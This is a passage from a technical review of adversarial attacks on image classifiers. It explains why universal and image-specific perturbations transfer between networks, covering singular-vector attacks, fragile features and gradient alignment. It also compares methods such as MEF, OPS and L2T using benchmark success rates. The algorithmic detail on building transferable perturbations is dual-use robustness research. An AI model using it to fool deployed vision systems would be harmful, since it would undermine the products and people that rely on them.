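The evidence has gaps, though. A positive average is a weaker condition than the theorem's minimum curvature in most directions, and the 85% comes from one small network. Many networks are also piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero inside each region and any bending happens at the borders between regions. To study second derivatives on MNIST, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, had to replace the piecewise linear units with smooth ones. Even then, the second derivatives of the loss were small, and the best perturbation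 that took them into account was almost parallel to the gradient. Both results can be right, because this study measured the loss around a single image, while the theorem concerns the boundary's shape across many. Curvature may matter much more for universal perturbations than for image-specific ones.

### Vectors that disturb an early layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored the boundary and looked for a vector that changes the output of one hidden layer as much as possible. If f_i(x) is the output of layer i, then for a small v

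f_i(x + v) − f_i(x) ≈ J_i(x)v

where J_i(x) is the Jacobian, the table of the derivatives of each output with respect to each input. They chose v to

maximise the sum of ‖J_i(x_j)v‖_q^q over a batch of pictures x_j, with ‖v‖_∞ = 10

The solution v is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. With q = 10, the largest changes in the layer's output count most. The algorithm multiplies its current estimate of v by the Jacobians, raises the absolute value of each entry to the power q − 1 while keeping its sign, multiplies by the transposed Jacobians, and keeps only the signs. It repeats these steps until v converges. The full matrix for one layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so the software computes only the matrix's products with vectors.

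With 64 images, the best layer gave fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. The objective uses no labels, so these results show that a strong disturbance inside the network can change many predictions without being steered towards a decision boundary.

The size of the disturbance predicts the fooling rate poorly. In VGG-16, the singular value was 1,166 for an early pooling layer and 6,283 for a later convolutional layer, but the fooling rates were 52% and 50%. VGG-16 has the larger singular value in all four layers for which Khrulkov and Oseledets list values for both VGG networks, but VGG-19 has the higher best fooling rate. This conflicts with their suggestion that networks with larger singular values tend to be easier to fool.

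Vectors computed from early layers resemble the patterns that most strongly activate edge detectors, and they add false edges to every picture. This could also explain why one vector fools different networks, since most image classifiers detect edges in their first layers. The vector computed on VGG-19 fooled ResNet50 on 47% of pictures, slightly more than the vector computed on ResNet50 itself did. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025) extended the method to sparse vectors, which have few non-zero entries, and reported that these also fool models with entirely different architectures.

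In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020) checked whether the early layers of different networks are alike by comparing average layer outputs using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the similarity was 0.57 in the first layer, 0.17 in the second and 0.01 in the sixth. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.60.

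They then trained a generator of universal perturbations with a loss that combines first-layer disturbance and the usual cross-entropy. The average white-box fooling rate on four networks was 7.0% with the first-layer term alone, 84.7% with cross-entropy alone, and 91.3% with the best mixture. To fool a network, a first-layer disturbance therefore has to carry through the later layers, where networks differ most.

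Convolution amplifies some patterns more than others. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so if the input is a regular wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency but stronger or weaker (ignoring the picture's borders). For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour cancels a uniform change in brightness but doubles the amplitude of a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. A network that relies on such filters is sensitive to fine stripes in any picture.

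Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, starts from the fact that the singular vectors of linear convolutional layers are Fourier basis functions, which are waves of a single frequency and direction. In experiments on various architectures and datasets, networks were sensitive to waves of particular frequencies. Tsuzuku says that such waves characterise at least a subset of universal and transferable perturbations. This caution is appropriate because the nonlinear steps between layers mix frequencies, so the exact result does not hold for a whole network.

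### The picture as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, treated a network's output scores as a description of its input and used correlations between these scores to measure how a picture and a perturbation influence each other. In a made-up example with three labels, the picture alone scores (6, 2, 1), the perturbation alone scores (1, 2, 9) and the two added together score (2, 2, 8). The combined scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the perturbation's scores and −0.65 with the picture's, so the perturbation determines the predicted label and the picture acts as a small disturbance.

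They concluded that universal perturbations contain dominant features. If so, an attacker's choice of pictures for constructing the perturbation should matter little. They used this idea to construct targeted universal perturbations from unrelated pictures, without the network's training data. But the account describes what happens in the output without explaining why such a faint pattern can affect it more than the photograph does. Explanations based on geometry and the sensitivity of early layers address that question.

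### Gradients that agree between networks

None of this guarantees that a second network has the same weakness. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a condition for it from the straight-line approximation of the loss. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. The victim's loss then rises by about

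Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ_victim‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. A white-box attacker has cos θ = 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box increase that transfers. Two unrelated gradients in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture would typically have a cosine of about 0.018. A cosine of 0.2 still looks low, but it gives about 11 times the increase. For a universal perturbation, the same approximation applies with the victim's gradient averaged over the pictures.

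The formula also contains the size of the victim's gradient, so some victims are easier to attack from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may exploit a peculiarity of one training run.

Experiments to test these ideas used models trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 5,900 images for the victim models and a different 5,900 for the surrogates. The models included linear classifiers, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The more closely two models' gradients agreed, the more similar the perturbations computed on them were, and the closer the black-box error rate came to the white-box one. Simpler surrogates generally worked better,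 even with a fifth of the training data. The main findings also held for classifiers that detect Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app.

Random forests have no gradients, and attacks on them show that transfer can have causes other than gradient alignment. Forests that classified digits were easy to fool. For example, one tree checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests that detected malware were much more robust, because the attacker could change at most 30 features and rarely affected enough trees to change the prediction. For differentiable models, gradient alignment predicts transfer, but it does not explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients.

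### Overlapping sets of directions

Tramèr and colleagues asked how many directions of attack two models share. For a given image, they searched for the largest set of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each raise the loss by at least a set amount. If each perturbation must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, the maximum number is 1/α², rounded down, provided this does not exceed the number of input dimensions. This is because the gradient's squared cosines with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With α = 0.2, the maximum is 25.

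They attacked two pairs of MNIST networks with a budget of 5 in the ℓ2 norm:

| Networks | Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The numbers are averages per picture. Random mixtures of the directions also usually worked. They fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time for the fully connected pair, and 80% and 63% of the time for the convolutional pair.

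The count does not measure the number of separate weaknesses, because all the directions partly align with the same gradient. Under the linear approximation, 25 such directions can exist only if a perturbation along the gradient has five times the necessary effect. The perturbations were also allowed to be large. For a logistic regression, the norm of 5 exceeded the average distance to the decision boundary along the line to the nearest digit of another class, which was about 4.

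The figure of 25 is nevertheless often cited. Cox and Bunzel (2025) cite it in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* when they argue that mapping all the shared subspaces is infeasible, although the figure was about 2 for the convolutional networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Cox and Bunzel propose measuring the similarity of networks' internal activations instead, and give thresholds for convolutional networks, but they report no experiment.

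Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the boundaries of different models. A neural network's boundary was 1.64 away from the picture on average along its adversarial direction, while a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first network's. An attacker who perturbs the picture slightly more than necessary to fool the first network will therefore often fool the second too. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together along random directions and along lines between real digits.

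Some shared perturbations come directly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues computed the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then used it to add a perturbation of norm 4 to every image, shifting it towards the other class. All the 3s receive the same vector and all the 7s receive its negative, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a linear model, but here the attacker doesn't need a model.

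| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The correct labels remained obvious to people. The shift works across pictures and models because any accurate classifier of these digits tends to use the difference between the averages. It is least effective on the convolutional network, whose layers preserve that direction less well.

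### Fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea to patterns much harder to see than an average digit. It defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust, or fragile, if an attacker who changes each picture within the budget can make that average negative. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are fragile. Networks trained on similar data should therefore learn similar fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should reverse them in others.

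Their main experiment trained a network on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Use an ordinary trained network to compute a small perturbation that makes it classify the picture as a cat.
3. Store the perturbed dog with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on many such pictures and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

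When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. It had hardly any visible evidence to learn from, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures. In a harder version, every picture of a class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible features would then answer wrongly on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

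To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. The theory predicts this, but with five architectures and one surrogate, some other similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

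*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) modifies the account by arguing that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones and may be easier to interpret than the perturbations suggest. A fragile feature might then be one that responds too strongly to a pattern people also recognise.

### When vulnerable models do not share adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues used a modified set of images of 3s and 7s to show that accurate but vulnerable models do not always share adversarial examples. If they always did, a model could resist transfer attacks only by resisting white-box attacks too. The researchers gave two pixels in the middle of each image values with opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel is informative by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the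 product identifies the digit every time.

On the original digits, attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. On the modified digits, both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the middle pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, and fooling both models required combining them. Models trained on the same data therefore share perturbations only if they also learn the same features from it. The researchers built the clue by hand and left open whether natural datasets contain anything similar.

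Adversarial examples can also fail to transfer between models of the same general kind. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations designed not to transfer. Networks trained on those perturbations did not become good classifiers. This supports the link between transfer and useful features, but it also means that some adversarial examples come from something other than useful features.

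### Tests that separate the accounts

Several of these accounts can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what a universal perturbation contains. If its effect came only from waves, it should still work when shifted sideways, and its strength should be spread over the whole picture. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* tested both predictions with targeted perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Universal perturbations kept part of their effect when shifted, while the success rate of image-specific ones fell to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels. But when the researchers tested 64 random patches of a perturbation separately, the most effective patches looked most like the target class, such as parts of a bird. This result favours dominant features over waves alone, at least for targeted attacks.

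The fragile-features account predicts that a network can learn real classes from universal perturbations as it can from image-specific ones. The same researchers repeated the mislabelling experiment with both kinds. Image-specific perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on normal pictures, but universal ones gave only 23.2%. Accuracy fell as they built each perturbation from more pictures, from 57.1% with two to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. One possible reason is that a network can memorise a few fixed patterns and ignore everything else. But the universal perturbations also transferred much less often to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16, even in a comparison limited to pictures on which the attack had fooled the surrogate. So a pattern can dominate one network's outputs on many pictures without being a feature that other networks use. Making a targeted perturbation work on more pictures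 may even reduce how well it transfers between networks.

Another question is whether networks need similar internal representations to share perturbations, or only similar responses to pixels. Two networks can respond identically to pixels but represent them differently. Rearranging the neurons in a hidden layer and adjusting the connections to match changes neither the network's outputs nor its input gradients. But a vector added directly to that layer will then affect different neurons.

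*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared universal perturbations of pixels with universal perturbations of internal representations, building them from 20 pictures of one class and aiming them at one other class. The pixel perturbations transferred to new classifiers. The representation perturbations fooled the classifiers they were built on but hardly transferred, even when optimised on as many as seven networks at once. The occasional exceptions were in the first layer, where Hashemi and colleagues also found the most similarity. The result favours explanations based on shared responses to the input, such as gradient alignment, over the idea that networks arrange their internal features in the same way.

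## Laboratory tests of transfer between image classifiers

How often a perturbation transfers depends on the network it was built on and the network it attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one universal perturbation on each of six ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested each one on all six. In the table of fooling rates below, rows show the network the perturbation was built on and columns show the network under attack.

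| Built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
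| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

The VGG-19 perturbation fooled each of the other networks on at least 53.6% of pictures, while GoogLeNet's fooled the others on 39.2% to 46.2%. Even the lowest of these rates is far above the 8.62% that Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu measured on VGG-16 for a random perturbation with the same size limit. But all six networks are convolutional and were trained on the same photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how well the perturbations would fool networks with a different design or different training data.

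### Related networks and one-way transfer

Transfer is strongest between networks of similar design. VGG-19 differs from VGG-16 mainly in having three more layers, and each one's perturbation fools the other about 73% of the time. The rates are about the same between CaffeNet and VGG-F, two similar eight-layer networks. The four rates within these two pairs average 73.1%, while the other 26 cross-network rates average 49.1%. VGG-F shares part of its name with VGG-16 but is much shallower, and its perturbation fools VGG-16 only 42.1% of the time. Hashemi and colleagues' comparison of layer outputs fits this pattern. VGG-16 and VGG-19 still responded similarly six layers in, while the responses of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 had almost nothing in common by then.

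Transfer between two networks can also be much stronger in one direction. VGG-16's perturbation fools VGG-F 63.4% of the time, about 21 points more than VGG-F's perturbation fools VGG-16. In Demontis and colleagues' straight-line approximation, the angle between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network the attacker starts from, so the angle cannot explain the difference. Some networks are easier to fool than others. Perturbations from the other five networks fool VGG-F 58.8% of the time on average, compared with 48.1% for VGG-19. Some perturbations also transfer better than others. Those from VGG-16 and VGG-19 have the highest average fooling rates on the other networks, 62.4% and 61.3%, but the lowest rates on their own networks, so a perturbation's fooling rate on its own network is a poor guide to how well it transfers.

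The direction in which perturbations transfer better between two networks can change with the attack method. In the 2017 experiment, the perturbation made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 at a rate of 63.4%, while the one made for ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 at 47.0%. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained networks to generate a perturbation for each picture, with the same limit of 10. Their rates were 68.4% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and 99.1% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. Two older generator methods also transferred better from ResNet-152 to VGG-16. A network that is a poor source of transferable perturbations under one method may therefore be a good one under another.

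### A benchmark with common settings

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 published transfer attacks and ran them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures and limited perturbations to 16/255. Untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. Most attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The undefended victims were three other convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and four vision transformers, which cut it into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. The benchmark also includes five defended models.

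These are the success rates of the three simplest attacks:

| Network | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |

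I-FGSM, which takes many steps, fools the surrogate network, ResNet-50, almost every time, but it does worse than single-step FGSM on all seven other networks.

The lowest rates may overstate the effect of the attack because they include mistakes the victim model makes on clean images. If the benchmark excluded those mistakes, as *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) recommends, I-FGSM's rate on ViT could be well below 7.5%.

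### Overfitting to the surrogate

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, compare transfer to generalisation in machine learning. A network can fit its training pictures so closely that it learns details peculiar to them and does worse on new ones. An iterative attack can likewise fit the surrogate so closely that it exploits features of the loss that other networks don't share. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) gives the same explanation for I-FGSM's poor transfer.

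To illustrate this with the earlier two-input example, let the surrogate's loss be 2a + b − 3ab, as before, and the victim's loss be 2a + b. The two losses differ only in the surrogate's product term, −3ab. The attacker sees only the surrogate.

| Attack | End point | Surrogate's loss | Victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Four steps of 0.25 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Four steps of 0.25 with momentum | (1, 0.25) | 1.5 | 2.25 |
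| Eight steps of 0.25 with projection | (1, −1) | 4 | 1 |

If each network misclassifies the image once its loss reaches 3, FGSM fools only the victim and the eight-step attack fools only the surrogate. Each step that lowers b raises the surrogate's loss through the product term but reduces the victim's loss. If the victim had the same product term, the eight-step attack would fool both networks, which is one way to see why attacks transfer more easily between related networks.

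Part of FGSM's advantage on other networks could come from the size of its perturbation rather than from I-FGSM's overfitting. FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full 16/255. I-FGSM's ten steps add up to 16/255 only for values that move in the same direction every time, so its perturbation is usually smaller in the ℓ2 norm. A PGD attack with longer steps would help to separate the two explanations, because more of its colour values would reach the limit.

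### Steadier gradients

Momentum, one of the earliest remedies, reduces the influence of any single gradient that conflicts with the earlier ones. In the two-input example, the surrogate's gradient alone would lower b at the third step. The earlier gradients would raise it by the same amount, so b doesn't change at that step. On ViT, momentum raises the success rate from 7.5% to 14.5%.

Another remedy is to average gradients over images near the current one. Suppose that along one direction the surrogate's loss is x + 0.5 sin(10x), a steady rise with a ripple on top. Its slope is 1 + 5 cos(10x), which varies between −4 and 6 and has the wrong sign at about 44% of points. Averaged over one full ripple, the slope is 1. If the ripple is specific to the surrogate and many networks share the steady rise, the average is a better guide for attacking a victim than the slope at a single point.

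Variance tuning uses this idea. It defines a correction V as the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the current picture, and adds it to the current gradient:

∇L(x) + V(x) = ∇L(x) + (average of ∇L(x′) over nearby x′ − ∇L(x)) = average of ∇L(x′)

The current gradient cancels, leaving the neighbourhood average. Combining this average with momentum gives VMI-FGSM, which fools ViT 31.9% of the time. The method takes more computation because each average requires 20 sampled points in the settings that Qiu and colleagues used.

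### Flat maxima

An attack can also search for a region where the loss is high throughout, instead of a single high point. Suppose one candidate perturbation gives a loss of 6, but its two neighbours each give 1. A second candidate and both its neighbours give 4. I-FGSM would select the first candidate. If the victim model's loss has the same shape but is shifted by one place, the first candidate's loss drops to 1, while the second's stays at 4.

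Qiu and colleagues score a region by the average loss E of points sampled in it, minus a multiple of the standard deviation σ of those losses:

maximise E − λσ

Random samples can all end up with similar losses, which makes σ uninformative. The method therefore moves each sample towards a worse place for the attacker before measuring it. Each round has four parts:

1. Sample 20 points around the current perturbed picture, changing each colour value by up to twice the attack's budget.
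2. Shift each sample slightly in a direction likely to lower the score, using gradients saved from the two previous rounds.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at each shifted sample and average the results.
4. Add the average to the momentum, take a sign step and project back into the budget.

The second part adds almost no computation because it uses the saved gradients, but ten rounds still need 200 gradients, compared with ten for I-FGSM. In the benchmark, where the attack appears as MEF (maximin expected flatness), it fools VGG-16 on 95.3% of pictures and ViT on 68.4%.

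Qiu and colleagues proved that two earlier attacks, RAP and PGN, are special cases of their own, MEF. RAP, which looks for the single worst point near the perturbed picture, reaches 23.8% on ViT. PGN, which penalises large gradients nearby, reaches 50.1%. This ranking suggests that measuring a region more thoroughly helps. But unlike RAP, PGN and MEF also average gradients over several sampled points, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledged that there was no theoretical analysis of why flatness should improve transfer.

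### Transforming the picture

Input transformations change the picture before the surrogate sees it. Gu and colleagues describe these attacks with one general objective:

maximise the average of L(f(T(x + δ)), y) over random transformations T, with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

f is the surrogate model and y is the true label. In the DIM attack, T is random resizing and padding. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions fails under most of these transformations, so the attack favours patterns that still work after them. DIM raises the success rate on ViT from 14.5% with momentum to 27.5%.

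*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) connects transformations with averaging by proving that adding Gaussian noise to the input and averaging limits how fast the gradient can change as the input changes. The paper's intuition is that abrupt changes tend to reflect one network's peculiarities, so smoothing them away leaves a gradient more useful for attacking other networks.

Newer attacks use more varied transformations. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture and fools ViT 54.3% of the time. L2T chooses a new combination of transformations at each step and reaches 63.2%. OPS, introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has the best result in the benchmark. It combines many transformations with random perturbations of the picture. A surrogate that receives a rotated picture acts like a slightly different network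 receiving the original, so the attacker is in effect attacking many networks built from one. OPS fools ViT 90.6% of the time and VGG-16 98.8%.

Guo and colleagues report that OPS succeeds more often than earlier methods and uses less computation. The benchmark does not test the claim about computation, because it gives every untargeted attack ten steps, however many gradients each step requires.

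### Attacking features, or changing the surrogate

Cross-entropy depends only on the surrogate's final output, while feature losses are used to disturb the outputs of a middle layer. The FIA attack hides random parts of the picture several times and computes how strongly each feature supports the true label each time. It averages these values to remove some of the noise and uses the averages as weights. The attack then lowers the features that support the true label and raises those that count against it.

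Attacking features does not always improve transfer. FIA raises the success rate on VGG-16 from the momentum attack's 57.9% to 71.2%, but lowers it on ViT from 14.5% to 12.6%, perhaps because the features it attacks matter more to convolutional networks. BFA, a later version that tries to suppress the surrogate's own features and strengthen those that other networks share, reaches 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT.

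An attacker can also change the surrogate, as DRA does by retraining it so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. Perturbations from the retrained surrogate fool ViT 75.3% of the time. They fool ResNet-50 itself 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than most other attacks do, but this matters little to an attacker who only wants to fool the victim model.

### Generators

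A generator moves most of the computation to a training stage. Nakka and Salzmann's generator takes a picture x and produces an altered picture x̂, which the program clips to the budget. The surrogate then processes both pictures, and training changes the generator's weights to increase

‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x̂)‖²

where f_ℓ is the output of a middle layer. Once trained, the generator needs one forward pass per picture and no gradients.

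Nakka and Salzmann chose the middle layers because early layers detect edges and colours, which take large perturbations to disrupt, and late layers detect objects in ways specific to one network. Middle layers respond to textures, which looked similar across the networks they examined. Their evidence was partly visual, however, and Hashemi and colleagues found little similarity between VGG and ResNet layers after the first layer. The two findings can be compatible, since networks may detect the same textures but arrange them differently. In the benchmark, the generator, listed as LTP, fools VGG-16 99.8% of the time and ViT 53.5% of the time.

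Hybrid networks, which combine convolution with a transformer, fall in between. *NAT* (2025) trained generators on VGG-16 to attack individual neurons and tested them on 41 ImageNet networks. With one attempt per picture, the average fooling rate was 25.0% on seven transformers and 53.6% on hybrid networks. With 40 attempts, using different generators, the rates rose to 53.5% and 79.1%. An attacker can reach the higher rates only if the victim allows that many attempts.

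### Several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack averages over several surrogates, so features peculiar to one of them have less influence. Wang and colleagues combined ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The plain ensemble fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, more than twice as often as the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone, but less than half as often as MEF with a single surrogate. Averaging cannot remove the many peculiarities that these four networks share because they are all convolutional.

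In Wang and colleagues' tests on the four transformers, plain averaging succeeds 54.4% of the time, and the four adaptive methods they cite range from 39.7% to 55.3%. These results hardly support their conclusion that methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or gradients outperform plain averaging. MBA, which samples many variants of the surrogate networks, does clearly better, at 71.0%. More variety among the surrogates seems to help more than adjusting their weights or gradients.

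### What the averages leave out

The benchmark's published averages cover 13 networks, including the surrogate and the five defended models. For an ensemble, four of the 13 are surrogates. Separate averages for the undefended victims give a different picture:

| Attack | Published average | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
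| I-FGSM with momentum | 38.3% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Plain ensemble | 66.8% | none (all surrogates) | 54.4% |
| BFA | 71.6% | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| LTP | 75.1% | 99.0% | 78.9% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

The published averages for FGSM and I-FGSM differ by less than three points. I-FGSM trails by 16 points on convolutional victims, but its near-perfect result on its own surrogate raises its average and largely hides this gap.

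These rates also cannot be compared with the 2017 results for universal perturbations. Nearly all the attacks in the benchmark compute a new perturbation for each picture, usually with many gradients on the surrogate, and the budget of 16/255 is 60% larger than the 2017 limit of 10/255. OPS's 90.6% on ViT therefore does not mean that one fixed perturbation could fool ViT on nine pictures out of ten.

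Many newer attacks do worse than older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average than it does. Of the 15 input transformations listed after DEM, a variant of DIM that averages over several sizes, seven have a lower average than DEM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. They say researchers often leave out the strongest earlier methods, or compare an input transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker. But VMI-FGSM computes many gradients per step for its neighbourhood averages, while some of the attacks it outperforms compute only one or two, so the order could change if all the attacks used the same amount of computation.

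Rounding and the choice of pretrained weights can also affect the results. Many studies test perturbed pictures as unrounded numbers, although an attacker usually has to save the picture as an ordinary image file, which rounds every colour value. The standard software library now supplies ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes these networks more robust, so the same attack may look stronger on the old weights than on the new ones.

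### Transfer within and between families

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues tested more directly whether perturbations transfer better between similar networks in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (September 2026). They trained a generator against one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used its perturbations on four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers. The networks in each family differed only in their training settings. Of the 2,336 perturbed pictures that the source network misclassified, the other ResNets also misclassified 82% to 91%, and the transformers 73% to 81%.

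These percentages overstate how much the perturbation itself transfers, because some pictures are hard for every network. One of the transformers misclassified about 22% of the pictures before the attack. The loss of accuracy is a better measure. The ResNets lost 39 to 56 percentage points and the transformers lost 25 to 40, so the two ranges barely overlap. The source network lost only 18 points, probably because it had been trained to resist this generator.

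Transfer among transformers can be even stronger. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, attacks computed on one vision transformer fooled others 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. The rates among convolutional networks were 72% to 82.4%, and they depended more on which network was the source and which the target. An attacker who knows only that the victim is a transformer therefore has good reason to use a transformer as the surrogate.

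*Season* (2026) still describes poor transfer from convolutional networks to transformers as a critical challenge. It attributes the problem to gradients that mix fine textures, which convolutional networks rely on heavily, with larger shapes, which matter more to transformers. Its method updates coarse and fine patterns separately and keeps the two updates perpendicular so that one doesn't undo the other. The method improved eight existing attacks. OPS's results suggest that the gap isn't fundamental, at least for undefended networks and a budget of 16/255.

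### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack transfers only if both networks make the same mistake, and they often make different ones. When the source and victim networks both misclassified a picture in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' experiment, they gave it different wrong labels 37% to 48% of the time if the victim was a ResNet and 54% to 57% if it was a transformer. A picture in CIFAR-10 has only nine possible wrong labels, compared with 999 in ImageNet.

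Wang and colleagues gave targeted attacks 300 steps instead of ten, again with ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. Most success rates were still far lower than for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 94.1% | 4.2% | 52.7% | 1.0% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
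| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

The plain ensemble's rate on ViT fell from 32.2% to zero. BFA produced the chosen label on only 24.8% of pictures even on ResNet-50, so not all of these failures are failures of transfer. By contrast, Self-University, which optimises the whole picture and a random crop together, succeeded every time on ResNet-50 but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT, a clear case of overfitting.

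Attacks designed to produce a chosen label often do better. The Everywhere attack tries to place evidence for that label in many small regions of the picture, so that victim networks relying on different regions may all detect it. It reaches 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT. Wang and colleagues call it the state of the art among input transformations, yet L2T, which they class as an untargeted method, has higher rates on all seven undefended victims. On Visformer, L2T produced the chosen label for 93.6% of pictures. Targeted transfer between undefended networks is therefore possible, but success against one network does little to predict success against another.

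## Universal perturbations across large pretrained vision models

Most of the classifiers in the laboratory tests were trained to assign one fixed list of labels from ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Developers now often start with a large network already trained on millions of images and build a captioning system or a medical classifier on top of it. If many products contain the same network, or close variants of it, one universal perturbation might disrupt them all.

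### CLIP as a shared component

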